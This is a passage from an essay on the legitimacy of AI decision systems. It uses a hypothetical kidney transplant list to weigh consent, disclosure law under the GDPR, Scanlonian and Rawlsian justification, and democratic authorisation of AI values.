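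The hospital would therefore need everybody's consent. Suppose that 199 of 200 patients agree to the list and one refuses. Whenever a kidney arrives, the hospital still has to decide whether to give it to her or to someone else. If the committee places her by hand at number 40, 160 patients each move down a place because of a judgment they never agreed to, since they consented only to the list. If the hospital drops the list for everyone, one refusal overrides 199 agreements. Any replacement, such as a lottery or order of arrival, would also need the consent of all 200 patients.

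Patients might all agree to a rule if none of them knew how it would affect them. But these patients know how old they are and whether they used to drink, so this consent is only hypothetical.

### Whether doctors must tell patients about AI

Consent is the normal basis for treatment in medicine, so the practical dispute is about what doctors have to disclose. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* separates three issues that people call "consent for medical AI": whether the patient consents to the treatment itself, whether the AI's role is material to that decision, and whether the hospital may lawfully process the patient's data. Doctors and ethicists disagree mostly about whether the AI's role is material.

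American law requires doctors to disclose material information. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some jurisdictions define this as what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others as what a reasonable patient would consider significant. Michelle Mello and colleagues, who have proposed a framework for deciding what to tell patients about AI tools, point out that doctors seldom mention older aids such as automatic readers of heart tracings, although these affect treatment too. But many patients seem to regard AI differently. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), 60% of American adults in recent surveys said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified.

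Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors have no general duty to disclose AI that supports their decisions. A doctor's advice also draws on half-remembered lectures and recent patients, and nobody expects her to list those. Surveys can't establish the duty either, because of the is-ought gap: how patients would react doesn't settle what doctors ought to tell them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment on learning that their doctor was gay, but gay doctors would not therefore have to tell them. Hatherley adds that a reasonable patient would probably not reject advice because software had informed it, since distrust of algorithms often persists even when they do better than humans.

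But some distrust is reasonable. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) discusses patients who object to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It notes that patients from groups that are poorly represented in a model's data may have good reason to doubt that it works for people like them. Whether the use of AI is material can therefore depend on the patient, and the doctor may not know which patients would care. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues on grounds of honesty that doctors should disclose a fact that matters to a particular patient, even if most people would consider it immaterial. It adds that patients may not think to ask.

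Patients disagree about whether they want to know when doctors use AI. In interviews and focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said he wouldn't ask a plumber which tool he used, while another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

Hatherley also warns that disclosure could protect hospitals instead of patients. If a system is unreliable, the hospital should fix it or stop using it, and a form that warns patients about the risk shifts responsibility onto them. This is a strong objection to treating disclosure as enough, but a weaker reason for not telling patients about the AI. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* points out that patients who know can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that staff would otherwise miss.

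Hatherley's argument also assumes that the AI only assists a doctor who still makes the decision. A committee that has changed its list twice in a year does not fit that description. Hatherley would presumably say that the model's role is too large, and that telling the patient about it would not fix that.

Legislators have begun to settle part of the question by requiring disclosure to patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that a 2025 Italian law requires it whenever a patient's care involves AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required it when patients interact directly with an AI system.

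### Explicit consent in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people consent to fully automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

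Under the GDPR, consent does not end the decision-maker's duties. A bank that relies on it must still let applicants ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data, which the decision-maker can use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent must also be freely given, and people can withdraw it. A separate directive covers the police and criminal courts. Its rule on automated decisions has no exception for consent, which is fitting because a defendant may not be free to refuse.

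The hospital would probably argue that Article 22 does not apply to the list because a committee approves it. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that kind of argument in 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, included a change that would let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, as Mondaq explains. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026, the member states' negotiators circulated a compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that kept the prohibition, but an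 explanatory passage still made the contract exception easier to use.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that final negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position, so Article 22 was still unchanged. A bank that can rely on the contract exception does not need the loan applicant's explicit consent. Britain, which had kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed an Act in 2025 to replace Article 22 with looser rules, which keep the explicit consent condition mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

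### Agreeing to an institution

Defenders of consent can ask people to agree to an institution rather than to each of its decisions. People who join a chess club accept its referee without approving each ruling, and patients who join a waiting list might similarly accept the hospital's way of running it. This reply also helps with the problem of the other patients, since everyone on the list would have agreed to the same institution.

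But people agree only to what they could reasonably expect at the time. Patients who joined when the committee ranked everyone by hand did not agree to the use of a model of public opinion. The hospital could mention the model in new patients' admission forms, but Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* criticises such "front-door consent". Patients rarely read or understand these forms, and they must sign or go without care at that clinic, whereas Simmons's board members could object to the Tuesday meeting without losing their seats.

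### Opting out

Another reply is to let people choose a human decision. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They base this on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as that AI systems may come to control important institutions. Hatherley finds this right too broad. Patients have had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment, but that did not give them a right to refuse it. A hospital would also have to run two systems side by side, which could take money and staff away from other patients.

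Temsah and colleagues distinguish two requests a patient might make. She may ask the hospital to prevent something, such as an outside company processing her records, or she may ask it to provide extra staff and a separate procedure. They think the first request usually has more force. They would respect refusals where this is safe and feasible, without punishing the patient with worse care, but they would not require a complete alternative service. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* goes further and proposes a clear option of human-only review without penalty, though it acknowledges that AI may be the only diagnostic tool available in some places.

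An opt-out works well when the decision mainly affects the person who opts out. A loan officer can review one application by hand without affecting the others. On the kidney transplant list, patients would ask for human review when they expected it to move them up, and each patient who moved up would push someone else down.

### Where consent is enough

Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best make a system legitimate when the stakes are low and people can reasonably go without the service. If the hospital offers software that picks convenient times for blood tests, the patient can understand the offer, refuse it without losing much and change her mind later. Her choice also has little effect on anyone else, so her consent is enough.

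When more is at stake for the person affected, her consent may still be necessary, but other conditions apply. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, but that permission does not excuse using an unreliable program to plan the operation. Likewise, a loan applicant's signature does not entitle the bank to use a model that wrongly refuses people from his neighbourhood.

Bail is different, because a court that needed each defendant's permission could hardly detain anyone. Simmons would say that the court may be justified in detaining a dangerous person even if it has no legitimate authority over him. The hospital could defend its list in the same way, but it would then be admitting that it has no answer to the patient's question about its right to rank her. Although she can turn down a kidney she is offered, she cannot authorise the hospital to refuse one to somebody else.

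## The view that decisions must be justifiable to those affected

Any of the 200 patients can refuse the kidney list for any reason, including a bad one, so the hospital will never get everyone's consent. Instead of requiring consent, some philosophers hold that the hospital may rank the patients only if it can justify its method to each of them, including those who lose out. On this view, a patient who just wants a kidney sooner can't block a fair rule, but the hospital can't dismiss her objection merely because everyone else is satisfied.

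T. M. Scanlon and John Rawls developed the best-known versions of this view, Scanlon to explain what makes an act wrong and Rawls to explain what makes political power legitimate.

### Scanlon's test

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. These principles are general rules for how people may treat each other. To test one, we imagine everybody following it and look for the person with the strongest complaint about how it affects them. Some complaints are unavoidable, as with any rule for sharing out scarce kidneys, so we then do the same for the alternatives. Roughly, a person can reasonably reject a principle if some alternative would leave nobody with a complaint as strong as theirs.

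Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time and does not add them up. In his example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, since no viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as what Jones is suffering. Someone who added up the disappointment of millions of viewers might leave him there until the match ended.

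Critics object that the number of people affected sometimes matters, for instance when rescuers can save either one person or five. Scanlon replied that a rule that ignored the extra people would give each of them a complaint. Philosophers still argue about whether this reply implicitly adds people's complaints together. The dispute matters less for the kidney list, because each kidney goes to one patient.

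### The drinking penalty under Scanlon's test

Suppose a kidney would give patient A 18 more years of life and patient B 8, and the patient who doesn't get it will die before another arrives. A used to drink heavily, and B did not.

In the company's formula, past heavy drinking cancels out 16 extra years of life, so B goes first. An alternative rule would count past drinking only if it affects how long the patient is likely to live with the kidney, and the estimate of 18 years already includes that effect.

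Under the company's rule, A loses 18 years of life because of something A can no longer change. Under the alternative, B loses 8 years. A has the stronger complaint if only years count, but B can appeal to responsibility. Scanlon accepts that people have less to complain about if they had a fair chance to avoid a burden by choosing differently. B could argue that A had the chance to stop drinking, while B did nothing to deserve coming second.

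The strength of that argument depends on whether the drinking contributed to A's kidney disease, whether a doctor warned A, and whether A could get treatment for alcohol dependence. The company never collected these facts. If the drinking had nothing to do with the disease, the penalty punishes A for an unrelated habit. The formula applies the same penalty to every former heavy drinker regardless of these facts. A can reasonably reject this rule because nobody would have as strong a complaint against the alternative.

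B might have the stronger case if, instead, each patient would gain ten years and A's disease came from drinking that A had continued after turning down treatment. B could then object to a rule that treated them exactly alike. Scanlon's test therefore allows decision-makers to consider a patient's past, but not to impose a flat penalty that ignores what might make that past relevant.

Someone could object that the test contributed very little here, and that the result came from a judgement about how much responsibility matters. Scanlon accepts that deciding what is reasonable takes moral judgement and that there is no formula for it. People who disagree about drinking will often disagree about whose complaint is stronger. But under the test they have to argue about what each patient stands to lose and could have avoided, which rules out some reasons for the penalty, such as disgust.

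### How this differs from a poll

The model predicted that 57% of the public would put B first. With the figures above, Scanlon's test puts A first, and would do so even if 95% of the public preferred B, because it counts only the reasons people have on their own behalf. A healthy respondent who thinks drinkers should wait their turn loses nothing if A gets the kidney, and so has no complaint to weigh against A's.

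A poll also gives a slight preference for B as much weight as a powerful argument for A. The majority may still be right about which patient should come first, but it would be right because of what the two patients have at stake.

Principles are also easier to argue with than survey data. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* argues that people can understand and evaluate a principle for AI more easily than a large dataset of choices about particular cases. A could dispute a rule that treats past drinking as equivalent to losing 16 years of life, but could hardly answer thousands of respondents who chose between imaginary patients.

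The hospital could still use a survey to prepare for the test. People on dialysis know what another year of waiting is like, and committee members may underestimate it. The patients' answers would be evidence of how strong each complaint is.

### Rawls and public reason

Rawls began with the fact that people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about religion, morality and how to live. Stone and Mittelstadt summarise his principle of legitimacy as the claim that power is legitimate only if its holders follow a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Reasonable people, in this sense, propose only rules they would accept themselves, and they recognise that others can disagree without being foolish or wicked.

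Those who hold power must therefore defend these essentials with public reasons, which all reasonable citizens could accept. Public reasons include the equality of citizens, freedom of speech, common sense and uncontroversial science. Private reasons depend on a religious, moral or philosophical outlook that other reasonable people do not share.

The philosopher David Estlund argues that a private reason does not necessarily justify coercion, even if it is true. If the Pope had a direct line to God's will, it still would not follow that anybody may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Raz, who holds that reasons are facts, would see this differently.

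Two members of the transplant committee might both want to move A down the list, one because they think drunkenness is a sin, and the other because of evidence that people who still drink heavily tend to lose their new kidneys sooner. Only the second has offered a public reason, though it would not apply to A if A has stopped drinking.

Public reasons can also support a rule that fails Scanlon's test. Everyone can see the point of saving as many years of life as possible. But a patient whose condition shortens her life might never reach the top of a list ranked only by expected years, and she could reasonably prefer a rule that gave her some chance.

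The German philosopher Rainer Forst treats justification as a basic right that each person can claim. *The Right to Justification* requires reasons to be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege they would deny to others or assumes that others share their values. The reasons must also be general, so they must answer the objections of everyone affected. Forst wants people to be able to demand such reasons in practice. A committee that decided in private that the patient near the bottom of the list had no reasonable objection would not have respected this right.

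### Justifying AI systems to the people they affect

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) applies Rawls's idea of public reason to decisions made by software. Some online lenders have assessed applicants by how fast they scroll through a website or whether they use capital letters correctly. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan on this basis and explains that the method has predicted defaults well in the past. The applicant might doubt the method, or think it unfair to judge one person by how others with similar habits behaved.

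Binns proposes that a bank should have to defend its decision system by standards, about both facts and values, that all reasonable people could accept. Explaining a decision to an applicant would change nothing if the bank's own standards always prevailed, but letting the applicant's standards always prevail would allow anyone with unusual views to veto even an accurate and responsible system. A bank that could only report that a neural network had produced the result might automatically fail Binns's test.

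The same standard limits what decision subjects can demand. Binns imagines landlords who used to favour tenants of a particular religion. A rental agency removes this bias from its data, and people who had benefited from it now find it harder to get a home. This doesn't give them a valid complaint, because their religion was never a reason that everyone could accept for favouring them.

Binns argues that systems must still be justified in a democracy with laws against discrimination, because legislators can't foresee what every system will do. Binns adds that having to justify a system forces its owner to state what it is for and what limits it must respect. The transplant committee, for example, would have to state the purpose of its list, which it has never done.

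Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling make a related argument about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values. Developers often want a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), they argue that these aims give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that people who defend them have not taken seriously the need to justify the system to everyone it affects. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes.

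*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that people affected by an AI system have different preferences, goals and needs, and that the principles would set out what each party can properly claim. In the kidney case, each patient has a claim to fair consideration, and the public arguably has a claim to some say in how a public hospital uses donated organs. A survey respondent's wish to see drinkers ranked last is a preference, and it is hard to see how it could give the respondent a claim over who receives a kidney.

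A fair process is meant to prevent engineers from imposing their own values. Steingrüber and Baum quote Gabriel and Keeling's warning that aligning AI with one moral outlook may lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". The kidney company did not impose its own view of drinking on A, but it imposed the majority's, and the survey gave A no chance to answer.

Other work on AI alignment also starts from agreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes basing shared standards on what people in a suitable position would fairly and impartially agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues that AI should approximate such agreements, for instance by simulating how people would bargain. The 2024 paper adds that when someone uses AI to exercise power over others, the AI's standards should be legitimate as well as fair. For example, a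 hospital that uses AI to rank patients by fair principles could still need to show that it was entitled to apply them.

### Explanation and justification

Suppose the hospital sends A a letter explaining how the points for expected life and past drinking put A behind B. The letter is accurate and complete, and A could check the arithmetic. But A still does not know why past drinking should count at all.

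In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people in A's position mainly need a justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the service will test it. His wish for a test explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for one without putting anyone at risk.

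They also imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates organs by sensible criteria but reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone can understand this program, but they will trust it less once they do. On the other hand, scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol works, yet people have trusted it for decades because trials and regulators have shown it to be safe and effective.

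Babic and colleagues also doubt that explanations of complex models really explain them. LIME, a popular tool, explains a single decision by fitting a simple model that approximates the complex one for similar cases. If a bank refuses Steve a loan, LIME might report how much more income he would have needed. Stacey, whom the same system also refused, would get an explanation that weights the factors differently. Both explanations come from simple models built after the decision, and neither describes how the system works in general. The kidney formula is simple enough to avoid this problem, but A still lacks a justification.

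Babic and colleagues would justify a patient's place in the queue for a kidney by considering how badly the patient needs one, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many good years it would bring. They would also consider whether some facts, such as race, should never count. In an extreme case, a system puts 50 White patients in their fifties who are in poor health ahead of 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties. We can see that this result needs a defence without knowing anything about the software. They allow that one might try to defend it if a fair coin had produced the order, so a justification may have to cover the process as well as the outcome.

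They think only some automated decisions need their own justification. Demanding one for each trade by a stock-trading program would make little sense, but a patient waiting for a scarce organ may have a right to one. Giving reasons lets others challenge the decision and treats the patient as someone the hospital owes an answer.

Other philosophers give explanation a larger role. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know how an institution makes decisions about them so they can plan around its rules and challenge its mistakes. If the hospital's records wrongly list A as a former heavy drinker, A is unlikely to correct the error without knowing that drinking affects the decision. A loan applicant who learns that his debts led to the refusal can pay some of them off before applying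 again.

Seth Lazar adds that the wider political community needs explanations too. He argues that power is legitimate only if members of the community can find out that those who hold it are entitled to it and are using it properly. Those who use computational systems to exercise power must therefore be able to explain those systems to the community, even if the person affected never asks.

These arguments for explanation are compatible with much of what Babic and colleagues hold, but they expose a weakness in relying on justification alone. The hospital might tell A that the list is designed to save as many years of life as possible. Many people would accept that as a good reason, but the drinking penalty makes it untrue of this list. A could not tell that it was untrue without knowing about the penalty.

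Babic and colleagues could reply that an auditor can compare the list with its stated purpose without looking inside the model. That should work for large patterns, but it could miss an odd rule that affects few patients. Babic and colleagues also compare the review of AI decisions to an appeal court, which assesses the reasons a trial judge gave, not what really moved her. But a judge who gives a reason is under some pressure to follow it in the next case. The kidney model will keep ranking patients the same way however good a reason the committee writes, or has a language model write. So A needs a justification and enough of an explanation to check that the justification fits the list.

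### Where public reason runs out

Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reasons help to justify a society's most basic rules, but they doubt that such reasons can settle detailed questions about how to design an AI system. Rawls required public reasons only for fundamental matters, such as basic rights and the roles of the main institutions. He wanted public reasons to be complete, meaning enough by themselves to answer most of the questions people use them for. He thought this much easier to achieve for a constitution than for particular policies.

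Their main example is a court that uses software to predict who will reoffend. The court can make two kinds of mistake: detaining people who would not have reoffended and releasing people who do. Reducing one kind usually increases the other. Here is an invented version with 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would reoffend if released:

| Score needed for detention | Would not reoffend, but detained | Would reoffend, but released |
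|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 | 50 |
| High | 30 | 110 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one spares 120 people a needless detention but releases 60 more people who will reoffend. Liberty is a public reason for the high threshold and safety for the low one, but neither determines how many needless detentions are worth accepting to prevent one crime. Reasonable people also disagree about relevant facts, such as how much detention harms someone's mental health, relationships and chances of finding work.

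The hospital would face the same difficulty even if it dropped the drinking penalty. It would still have to decide how many years on the waiting list should count as much as one extra year of expected life. Nearly everyone could accept that both matter, but they might still defend quite different numbers.

One possible reply is that less disagreement is reasonable than it seems. In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) count a disagreement as reasonable only if it is rational, would survive flawless reasoning on both sides, does not come from one side having better evidence, and is between people with adequate moral motivation. They argue that some divisive policies, including certain vaccine mandates, are publicly justifiable by this standard. Even libertarians have reason to accept such mandates, because going unvaccinated in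 a deadly pandemic puts other people at serious risk.

This may remove some disputes, but probably not the one about detention. We have no reason to think that flawless reasoners with the same evidence would all give liberty and safety the same weight. Muralidharan and colleagues themselves find reasonable disagreement in a detailed case where a bank that uses an algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears once researchers take income, assets, education and credit history into account, but the minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination elsewhere. Whether the algorithm is objectionably biased depends on disputed views about equality and who is responsible for injustice.

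They hold that when reasonable moral theories conflict over what people may demand of others, we should follow the least demanding one. This rule gives the bank an answer, though critics of the algorithm will say the rule favours those who benefit from the way things are. It helps the hospital much less, because giving a kidney to one patient means another goes without, and it is unclear which ranking would be the least demanding.

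Another reply is that some AI systems are part of what Rawls called the basic structure of society, the main institutions that shape people's lives. In a 2022 essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argued that AI systems used in such institutions must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. A scoring system that every court in a country uses might well qualify, as might a national system for allocating organs.

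Stone and Mittelstadt accept this as a possible exception. They think public reasons are complete enough for questions about the basic structure. They allow a similar exception where the people affected share many beliefs, as members of a profession sometimes do. But even if a court's software belongs to the basic structure, the court still has to choose a threshold. Gabriel's argument gives a stronger reason to demand a public justification for that choice, but it doesn't make one easier to find.

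### Leaving the rest to a fair procedure

Public reasons can be useful even when they leave more than one acceptable answer. They would exclude a ranking by race, a penalty based on disgust, and a formula that counts the same medical risk twice. Suppose the hospital is left with two rules, one that gives more weight to waiting time and one that gives more weight to expected years. It could defend either rule to every patient and use a fair procedure to choose between them. A patient who lost out would then get one reason for limiting the choice to those two rules and another for the choice between them.

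Schuster and Kilov observe that public health officials and car designers often make morally controversial decisions that people have good reason to accept. They attribute this to democratic institutions overseeing these decision-makers, at least indirectly, and to the decision-makers being able to give reasonable justifications that others can use to challenge them. Schuster and Kilov would apply both conditions to AI. On this view, a company could not make up for a lack of oversight by giving good reasons.

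A lottery could decide close cases. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If one patient's claim is somewhat stronger than another's, the hospital might give the first a 60% chance of the kidney and the second a 40% chance, whereas the present list gives the second no chance.

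Babic and colleagues think it would ordinarily be wrong to allocate organs at random, although they might accept a lottery for scarce vaccines in an emergency. Their objection is strongest against a lottery that ignores how much each patient needs the kidney, and weaker against one that the hospital uses only when it has no good reason to choose one patient over another. A weighted lottery still requires somebody to judge how strong each claim is, so small errors in the scores matter less, but the disagreement behind them remains.

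Steingrüber and Baum raise two difficulties for any attempt to base AI systems on what everyone affected could accept. People who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide a system, and anything added to fill the gaps lacks the justification that agreement was supposed to give. A fair procedure could supply that justification, but its rules depend on moral assumptions that some people might reasonably reject.

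The hospital would face this problem if it put its two remaining rules to a vote. Healthy people would vastly outnumber patients in a vote of the whole public, while a vote of only the patients on the list would give no say to people who will need a kidney in five years. Scanlon's test would help exclude some procedures, such as a vote that shut patients out, but several would probably survive, and someone would need the right to choose among them.

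## The view that those governed must authorise the power

Suppose the committee itself chooses between the two remaining rules and picks the one that gives more weight to expected years. A patient who would have done better under the waiting-time rule can ask why a handful of committee members got to choose and she did not, even if the hospital had a good reason for its choice. On the democratic view, the hospital can answer her only if its power comes from procedures that gave her as much say as anyone else.

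### The complaint against being ruled

The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff developed a version of this view that Stone and Mittelstadt adopt. On this view, people who live together want incompatible things, so everyone will sometimes have to accept decisions they dislike. It is objectionable, however, for some people to decide for others who have no comparable power over them, because this makes the two groups unequal even if those in charge are kind. For example, a servant whose master grants every request still depends on the master's goodwill.

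Democracy is supposed to remove this inequality by giving everyone equal influence over the decisions that govern them. Stone and Mittelstadt define equal influence as each person having the same capacity to affect the outcome. The losers of a fair vote have to accept the result, but the winners do not command them, because everyone had one vote.

Unlike a defence based on Condorcet's theorem, the argument does not depend on voters deciding well. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that sharing power more equally does not guarantee good results. The public might, for example, authorise a drinking penalty that is unfair to patient A. Stone and Mittelstadt still want public reasons to justify a society's most basic rules. This requirement would stop a majority from authorising a ranking by race, but it would allow many poor policies.

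Equal influence also does not require a vote. If the hospital tossed a coin to choose between its two rules, nobody would have influence over the result, so everybody's influence would be equal. A coin toss may therefore be an acceptable way to choose between two defensible rules. But somebody has to decide to use a coin toss and select the two rules, and the patient can ask what entitles them to make those decisions.

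### Setting limits and leaving the details to experts

Millions of people can't vote on every detail of every AI system, so they need representatives, who will have more influence than the people they represent. Kolodny, as Stone and Mittelstadt present his view, would keep representatives answerable to the public. People should choose them in free and fair elections, based on clear policies that then limit what they may do in office. People also need good information and ways to contest decisions between elections. Existing democracies meet these conditions to some extent, so Stone and Mittelstadt would rely on their current legislatures and regulators.

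Another objection is that neither voters nor politicians know enough to design software. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that they don't have to, and compare AI with insurance. Parliaments and regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and what discrimination the law forbids, but insurers set each customer's premium themselves within those limits.

Under a similar arrangement for kidneys, a legislature could allow hospitals to use software to rank patients and put a public transplant authority in charge of the priorities. The authority would hold hearings and decide how much weight to give waiting time relative to expected years of life, and whether to consider past drinking at all. The software company would estimate how long each patient is likely to live and write the code.

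It is difficult to decide which choices are technical. A law that left "the details" to experts would again let the company decide which facts about patients could count. The legislature would have to list the choices it reserved for the authority, and update the list as new choices came to light.

Another problem is that rich and well-organised people have more influence than others in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt follow Viehoff in holding that a procedure gives less legitimacy the further it falls short of equal influence, and that some fall so far short that they give none. On this account, an elected government with unequal campaign funding could still give the hospital more legitimate authority than a software vendor could.

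German constitutional law applies a similar idea. Engel explains that it traces public power back to the voters in two ways. A statute must explicitly permit any interference with freedom or property, and the officials who act on it must owe their appointment to a government that parliament put in office. Private bodies can sometimes exercise delegated powers, but this needs a special justification, such as superior expertise.

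Engel warns that lawmaking power could shift to private firms if governments rely heavily on the firms' language models to prepare rules. Engel and colleagues gave four models several moral dilemmas, including whether to sacrifice one patient, who would otherwise survive, to save five others. Claude was very reluctant to do this, while the other three models were willing. Instructions to reason differently had a clear effect on Gemini and hardly any on Llama. A health ministry that asked a model to help draft transplant priorities might therefore get a different draft from each supplier, though no voter had chosen between the suppliers' values.

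### Why answering a survey is not voting

The hospital might say it already has the public's authorisation, because thousands of people took the survey and the company counted their answers equally. The Moral Machine's creators, whom Schuster and Kilov quote, made a similar claim when they said it could help us "to decide, as a community, what we believe to be right or wrong".

Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourced judgements would not authorise a system even if everyone affected contributed. They compare two ways to decide whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on a transplant list. In a referendum, people know the proposal in advance, have time to argue about it, and can see how each vote counts towards the result. Those who lose have a good political reason to accept the outcome, even if they think it morally wrong. If researchers instead collect judgements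 about imaginary patients and train a model on them, there is no proposal to debate, because the policy does not exist until training ends. Participants don't deliberate together and can't tell what effect their answers had.

Suppose a respondent to the kidney survey thinks past drinking should not count against a patient. The company shows her a 35-year-old who never drank heavily and a 60-year-old who did, and she chooses the younger patient because of age. Taken alone, her answer fits a drinking penalty just as well as a preference for the young, and fitting the formula to it would increase the weight given to both factors. With thousands of varied pairs, the company can separate the two effects across the whole sample. But this respondent never had the chance to vote against the penalty, and one of her answers may have counted as evidence for it.

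Because its formula is simple, the company could fix much of this by publishing the weights, explaining that past heavy drinking cancels out 16 extra years of life, and letting the public debate and vote on that rule. Schuster and Kilov's complaint that people cannot understand the policy applies better to a neural network with millions of parameters. But if the public voted for the rule, its authority would come from the vote, not from the survey that helped to draft it.

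### Human feedback and written principles

Developers of large language models use more elaborate methods, and Schuster and Kilov extend their objection to two of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and say which is better. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then use its predictions as a reward to train the first.

The people giving feedback do not know what general policy the model will learn from it. Schuster and Kilov imagine trainers who want a hiring system to treat men and women alike when all else is equal. But "all else" could include so many things that the system might still make decisions the trainers consider biased against women. They also cite Casper, Davies and colleagues, who pointed out in 2023 that the usual methods treat disagreement between trainers as noise, which lets the majority's view prevail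 without a vote.

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, looks more promising because it starts from written principles. Developers write a list called a constitution, and the model learns by judging possible answers against it. The public could debate and vote on this list before training.

Schuster and Kilov grant that public approval would give people a good reason to accept a system's principles, but not the decisions it makes once trained. Suppose the public approves a constitution for a system that advises judges on sentencing. The constitution's principles include serving the common good, correcting historical injustice and putting marginalised communities first. After training, the system recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences, perhaps because it gives the common good more weight than the other two principles. The public did not vote for that ordering and could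 not have predicted it from the list.

The same objection could apply to judges. Voters can't foresee how judges will apply a law that mentions "the public interest", and we don't usually conclude that the rulings lack democratic authority. The cases still differ, because judges publish their reasons and a legislature that dislikes a ruling can change the relevant clause with a fair idea of what will follow, whereas rewording one principle and retraining a model may change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. The difference would be smaller if an elected body could test the trained system on many cases and reject it before any court used it. Schuster and Kilov's own proposal also relies on indirect democratic oversight and on reasons that people can challenge.

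### Choosing values and implementing them

Steingrüber and Baum think it is a mistake to fault crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI for not being democratic ways to choose values. They see these as techniques for getting an AI system to follow values, which is a separate task from deciding what those values should be. Either a panel of ethicists or the public could write a constitution or supply the training judgements.

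This seems right about constitutional AI, where the list exists before training and people can ask who wrote it. It is less convincing about the kidney survey. The judgement that past drinking should cancel out 16 years of life came from the fitting, so the technique settled a question of values that no person or institution had answered. Schuster and Kilov's objection therefore still applies to anyone who goes straight from the survey to the list.

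Steingrüber and Baum then ask why the public should choose the values at all, instead of experts. One common answer is that nobody can prove which values are correct, so a developer who imposes some on everyone else is coercing them without justification, and a democratic choice would supply the missing justification. They argue that this answer depends on four claims:

1. The values built into an AI system can coerce people.
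2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Leaving the choice to experts could not prevent unjustified coercion.

They illustrate the claim about coercion with an AI assistant that will not buy meat because of the values its developers gave it. Any coercion would come from the developers, just as someone can coerce a partner by controlling the partner's use of a bank account. But a user who can easily buy meat elsewhere is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. The refusal becomes coercive if everyone has to shop through that one assistant.

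This also casts doubt on the claim that experts could not prevent the problem. If people can always choose between rival AI systems with different values, no one is coerced into accepting a single set of values, whether experts or voters chose it. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against AI monopolies and against all systems having the same values.

Their examples, however, are about people who use AI systems. For people who are only subject to the decisions, competition between AI systems is a weak substitute for a say in the rules. The hospital uses the list, not the kidney patient. If six companies offered rival models, the hospital could choose between them, but the patient would have to accept its choice unless she changed hospitals, which may be impossible.

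The claim that the coercion would be unjustified assumes that coercion is wrong unless someone can justify it. Steingrüber and Baum ask how people who are so unsure about values can be sure of that, and suggest that we may be more certain of some moral claims than others. Most people are surer that coercion needs a good reason than they are about how much past drinking should count.

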